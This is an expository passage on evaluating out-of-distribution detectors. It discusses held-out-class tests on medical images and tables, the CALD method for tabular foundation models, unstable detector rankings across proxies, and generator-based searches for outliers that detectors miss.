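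One could argue that held-out classes are a more useful test because they are harder to detect than recording errors and new sites. Results on medical images give this some support. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) trained chest X-ray classifiers on ten of 14 findings and tested detectors on three kinds of unknown: unrelated images such as handwritten digits, X-rays taken from the wrong angle or of children, and X-rays with one of the four held-out conditions. Many detectors coped with the first two kinds, but none was significantly more accurate than guessing on the held-out conditions across all the trials.

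The reply is weaker for confidence-based scores. The plain network in the medical benchmark was more confident about most patients from the other collection than about patients from its own, which gave an AUROC of 0.134. An operator who chose this score because it did well on held-out classes would have a detector that rates corrupted and foreign records as more in-distribution than normal ones.

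### Labels that divide similar rows

Labels can also split a dataset where its columns show no boundary. Wine grades and the medical benchmark's age limit of 70 are examples. Patients aged 69 and 71 can have nearly the same measurements. None of the benchmark's detectors exceeded 0.52 for the age split on eICU or 0.57 on MIMIC-IV.

A simple calculation indicates how much of such a result can come from the labels. Suppose one column in a wine dataset is normally distributed within each quality grade, with a standard deviation of 1, and its averages for neighbouring grades are 0.5 apart. A researcher trains on grades 1 and 3 and holds out grade 2. Even the Neyman-Pearson test, which uses the exact distributions of both the training and held-out data, has an AUROC of only 0.54. The AUROC rises to 0.64 if the averages are 1 apart and to 0.97 if they are 3 apart.

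The best possible AUROC also depends on where the held-out grade lies on the scale. With averages 0.5 apart, training on grades 1 and 2 and holding out grade 3 raises it from 0.54 to 0.70. A researcher who compared these two experiments might wrongly conclude that the detector works better on high-quality wines.

When a detector scores near 0.5 on a held-out class, one can train an ordinary classifier on labeled rows to separate that class from the known ones. If a good classifier with plenty of rows also scores near 0.5, the columns probably contain little that separates the classes, and the low score should not be attributed to the detector. If the classifier succeeds, the columns contain information that the detector misses.

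Missing an overlapping class sometimes matters little, as when a grade 2 wine is graded 1 or 3. But a low AUROC doesn't mean the mistakes are minor. One of Cao and colleagues' held-out conditions was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The detectors missed it, even though doctors regularly diagnose it from chest X-rays.

### Unfamiliar rows and harmful shifts

An operator may care less about whether rows are unusual than about whether the classifier's predictions have become worse. *When to Trust a PFN* derives a formula that separates the two questions. Let P be the distribution before the shift. For each combination of row and label, let r be how many times as common it is after the shift, and let ℓ be 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then

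drop in accuracy = average over P of (r − 1)ℓ.

A shift changes accuracy only if it changes the share of rows that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose that share is 10%. If a shift makes all of these rows twice as common, accuracy drops from 90% to 80%, and if it makes them half as common, accuracy rises to 95%. A shift that only changes the mix among correctly classified rows leaves accuracy the same, however different the data look.

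Detectors can raise an alarm even when a shift improves accuracy. In one test on Adult, a dataset for predicting high incomes, the shifted rows describe women. Women in the dataset are less likely to have a high income, so predictions of a low income are more often right. Accuracy rose by 9.4 points, but 12 of 15 established detectors raised an alarm almost every time.

The formula assumes that every combination of row and label after the shift could also have occurred before it. This rules out unknown classes, whose rows the classifier always gets wrong. Testing with held-out classes therefore covers only one kind of harm and does not measure how often a detector raises an alarm over harmless changes.

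Such changes can reduce accuracy very little. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse nine of these models predict after a shift. For example, they trained on survey answers from the rest of the United States to predict voter turnout in the South, and they predicted lead levels in children's blood across a change in household poverty. They report that the AUROC for the prediction task itself fell by 0.003 to 0.060, with the smallest losses for the change of region. The evidence is limited because they used only three tables, one of which had just 278 ID test rows. Sampling error on that table is about 0.03, as large as many of the reported losses.

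### A detector for harmful shifts

*When to Trust a PFN* proposes a method called CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement) for tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL. It tests a batch of unlabelled rows, 128 in the experiments, instead of single rows:

1. Set aside some labelled ID rows that are not in the model's context. These are the anchor.
2. Run the model on the new batch and record the class it predicts for each row.
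3. Train only the decoder, the last layers of the network, for 50 steps. The training rewards correct labels on the anchor and penalizes the decoder for repeating its own predictions on the batch.
4. Record the anchor loss, which is the average of −log p(correct class) over the anchor rows.
5. Restore the original decoder and repeat steps 2 to 4 with 50 batches of known ID rows.
6. Raise an alarm if the new batch's anchor loss is lower than about 95% of the losses from the ID batches.

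A low loss is suspicious because the two goals in step 3 conflict when a batch is ordinary. Suppose a batch from the toy table contains ordinary rows near (6,0). Training the decoder not to assign them to the second class also worsens its predictions for anchor rows near (6,0), so the anchor loss stays high. If the network represents the batch quite differently from the anchor rows, the decoder can change its predictions for the batch without affecting those for the anchor rows, and the loss falls.

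With fixed settings, the conformal argument limits the false-alarm rate to 5% + 1/51, or about 7%. This limit doesn't cover the main results, because the experimenters chose the learning rate for each data set using known OOD data. They report similar average performance with a fixed learning rate. Their theorem about detection applies only to extreme shifts, and its condition failed on all ten data sets where they checked it. The interaction between the two goals still appeared on nine of the ten.

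The experiments cover 14 data sets. Seven are ordinary tables, and seven contain images or texts that a pretrained network has turned into columns. A shift counts as harmful if it lowers accuracy by more than 4.8 points, which gives seven harmful and seven harmless shifts. A good detector should raise an alarm on the harmful ones and stay silent on the harmless ones. These are averages of the published rates:

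| Detector | Alarms, 7 harmful shifts | Silence, 7 harmless shifts | Alarms, 2 harmful tables | Silence, 5 harmless tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% | 86% | 44% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% | 86% | 42% |
| Highest class probability | 95% | 45% | 87% | 34% |
| GradOrth, based on gradients | 76% | 64% | 62% | 63% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 86% | 14% | 100% | 5% |

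Over all 14 data sets, CALD with TabICL has the best balance between flagging harmful shifts and not flagging harmless ones. With TabPFN, CALD misses many more harmful shifts than the highest class probability does, and flags harmless ones about equally often. The nearest-neighbour distance flags almost any shift, so it looks excellent if the test includes only harmful ones.

The evidence for ordinary tables is thinner, because only two of the harmful shifts involve one. On Covertype, a table of forest types, accuracy fell by 83.5 points and 11 of the 15 established detectors raised an alarm every time. On UCI Heart, CALD raised an alarm 71% of the time, and 10 of the 15 did so more often. The results also depend on where the line between harmful and harmless shifts is drawn. Accuracy on Bank Marketing fell by 4.4 points, which is classed as harmless, so an alarm there counts as false.

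CALD also responded to the size of harmless changes. In a simulation, moving the rows along the boundary between two classes left accuracy unchanged. The detector stayed near chance for a move of 0.7 standard deviations but raised alarms at 2.1 and 7.1. No detector that relies on unlabelled rows can avoid such errors entirely, because those rows don't show where the classifier is wrong. *When to Trust a PFN* lists unknown classes and engineering errors as outside its scope, so CALD can't replace a held-out-class test or catch the swapped columns.

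### Whether the best detector stays the best

An operator who uses a proxy to choose between detectors needs the detectors to rank in the same order on the real unknowns. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tested whether rankings hold across 16 pairs of ID and OOD image data sets. They trained the same kind of network each time and used no OOD images for tuning.

| Comparison | Wins with all training images | Wins with 10% of them |
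|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance over ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis distance over highest class probability | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| ODIN over highest class probability | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |

No detector was best in every comparison. The ranking also depended on the amount of training data, which Tajwar and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of estimating the Mahalanobis distance's covariance matrix. For the 512 features of their network, this matrix has about 131,000 separate entries, while a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set is only 5,000 images. A detector chosen in a small pilot study may therefore not be the best one with more training data.

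Two artificial examples show that the reversals can be extreme. In the first, the unknown rows lie far from the class boundary, and a nearest-neighbour distance has an AUROC of 1 while the highest class probability has an AUROC of 0. In the second, the unknown rows lie near the boundary, close to a few stray ID rows. The highest class probability then has an AUROC of 1, but the distance has an AUROC of only 0.325 because the stray rows keep the unknown rows' nearest-neighbour distances small.

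Tajwar and colleagues count wins and give no rank correlations, but some can be calculated from AUROCs published in other studies. Spearman's correlation is 1 if two tests put the detectors in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The image results in the table below come from *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022). The medical results are for the seven detectors that model ID rows directly.

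| Detectors | Proxies compared | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 for CIFAR-10 images | House numbers and celebrity faces | 0.36 |
| 7 for medical tables | On eICU, the other collection and ethnicity | 0.94 |
| 7 for medical tables | On eICU, the other collection and a column multiplied by 10 | 0.58 |
| 7 for medical tables | On MIMIC-IV, the other collection and first care unit | 0.56 |
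| 7 for medical tables | Ethnicity on eICU and first care unit on MIMIC-IV | −0.39 |

With so few detectors, these correlations are imprecise, but they clearly vary. The normalizing flow causes much of the disagreement in the last row. It was the best of the seven at detecting other ethnicities on eICU and the worst at detecting other care units on MIMIC-IV, where its AUROC of 0.318 was well below chance. Similarly, Cao and colleagues found that the detectors that worked best on their medical images were almost the opposite of those that Shafaei and colleagues had found best on ordinary photographs, even though both groups used the same code for the detectors they had in common.

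Some preferences between methods do carry over. ODIN beat the highest class probability on most of the 16 pairs with both amounts of training data, so a consistent win over many proxies is some evidence for a method. But the 16 pairs involve only three ID data sets, all of images, so they provide less evidence than 16 independent trials would.

### Searching for outliers that a detector misses

Testing on more OOD sets still leaves gaps within each set. A few thousand photographs of house numbers can't include every combination of colour, angle and lettering. Yoon and colleagues' method, Evaluation-via-Generation, searches those gaps for images that a detector accepts:

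1. Choose an OOD data set, such as house numbers.
2. Build a generator that turns a short list of numbers, z, into an image. One version rotates, moves and stretches an existing image, another changes its colours, and a third is a neural network trained to produce new house numbers from 64 values.
3. Start from a random z and compute the detection score of its image.
4. Make a small random change to z. Keep the change if the score falls. If the score rises by s standard deviations, keep the change with probability e^−s, which is 37% for a rise of one.
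5. Repeat step 4 for 2,000 steps and save the image with the lowest score.
6. Run 5,000 such searches and compute the AUROC between the saved images and ordinary ID images.

Occasionally accepting a worse image lets the search leave a dead end. The method needs only the detector's scores, not its internal workings.

Yoon and colleagues applied this to 11 detectors for CIFAR-10 that all did well on ordinary house numbers. With the neural generator, AUROCs fell from between 0.935 and 0.998 to between 0.005 and 0.893:

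| Detector | Ordinary house numbers | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| CSI, a distance score in self-supervised features | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.997 | 0.620 |
| SNGP | 0.994 | 0.488 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.993 | 0.169 |
| NAE, an autoencoder variant | 0.935 | 0.005 |

Each saved image is the worst of about 2,000, so the results after the search do not estimate performance on typical house numbers. Every detector misses some images, so some decline is inevitable. The search is more useful for showing what kinds of images each detector misses and how these differ between detectors. The Mahalanobis detector, for example, accepted pink and cyan images with high confidence. Outlier exposure and CSI each detected the other's worst cases, which suggests that running both would catch more than either alone.

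The ranking of the 11 detectors changed less than their AUROCs, with a Spearman correlation of 0.81 between the two columns. For these detectors, using a different OOD set changed the ranking more than searching for the worst house numbers did. The search is also limited to images its generator can produce, and a generator trained on house numbers will not produce a face.

Generated table rows are harder to check than generated images, because a person can see that a picture still shows a house number but can't be sure that a row of prices and weights still describes a bicycle. If the search turns a bicycle's values into those of a lamp, the detector isn't making a mistake when it accepts the row. A generator for tables therefore needs limits from someone who knows the products, such as the lowest weight a bicycle can have.

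### Tests for the remaining gaps

Each of these problems calls for a different test:

| Gap | Test | What the test still leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Unit errors and sensor faults | Apply realistic faults to ID rows and try to detect them | Faults that nobody thought of |
| A new site | Leave out all the data from one site, and repeat for each site | Sites that differ in ways the known ones don't |
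| New sellers or periods | Leave out whole entities, as NEO-Tab does | Changes larger than those between known entities |
| Arbitrary labels | Train a classifier with the held-out labels | Whether missing the class would matter |
| Alarms over harmless changes | Include shifts that leave accuracy unchanged | Harmless changes outside the test |
| Changing rankings | Choose on some proxies and test on others | Unknowns unlike any of the proxies |
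| Blind spots within one kind of outlier | Search with a generator | Anything the generator can't produce |
| Errors that leave the columns looking normal | Label a sample of deployed rows | Rare errors |

Results for held-out classes and other kinds of shift should be reported separately. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 on held-out classes and 0.15 on unit errors is good at detecting new classes but dangerous to rely on for unit errors, because it usually scores inputs with those errors as more normal than correct inputs. The average AUROC of 0.55 hides this difference and suggests that the detector is slightly better than guessing on both.

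Labelling deployed rows is the only test in the table that would catch the swapped columns. A few labels are enough to detect an accuracy of one third, but detecting a small decline takes many more. With 400 random rows and a true accuracy of 90%, the estimate has a margin of error of about 3 points. An unknown class that makes up 0.1% of rows would probably not appear among those 400.
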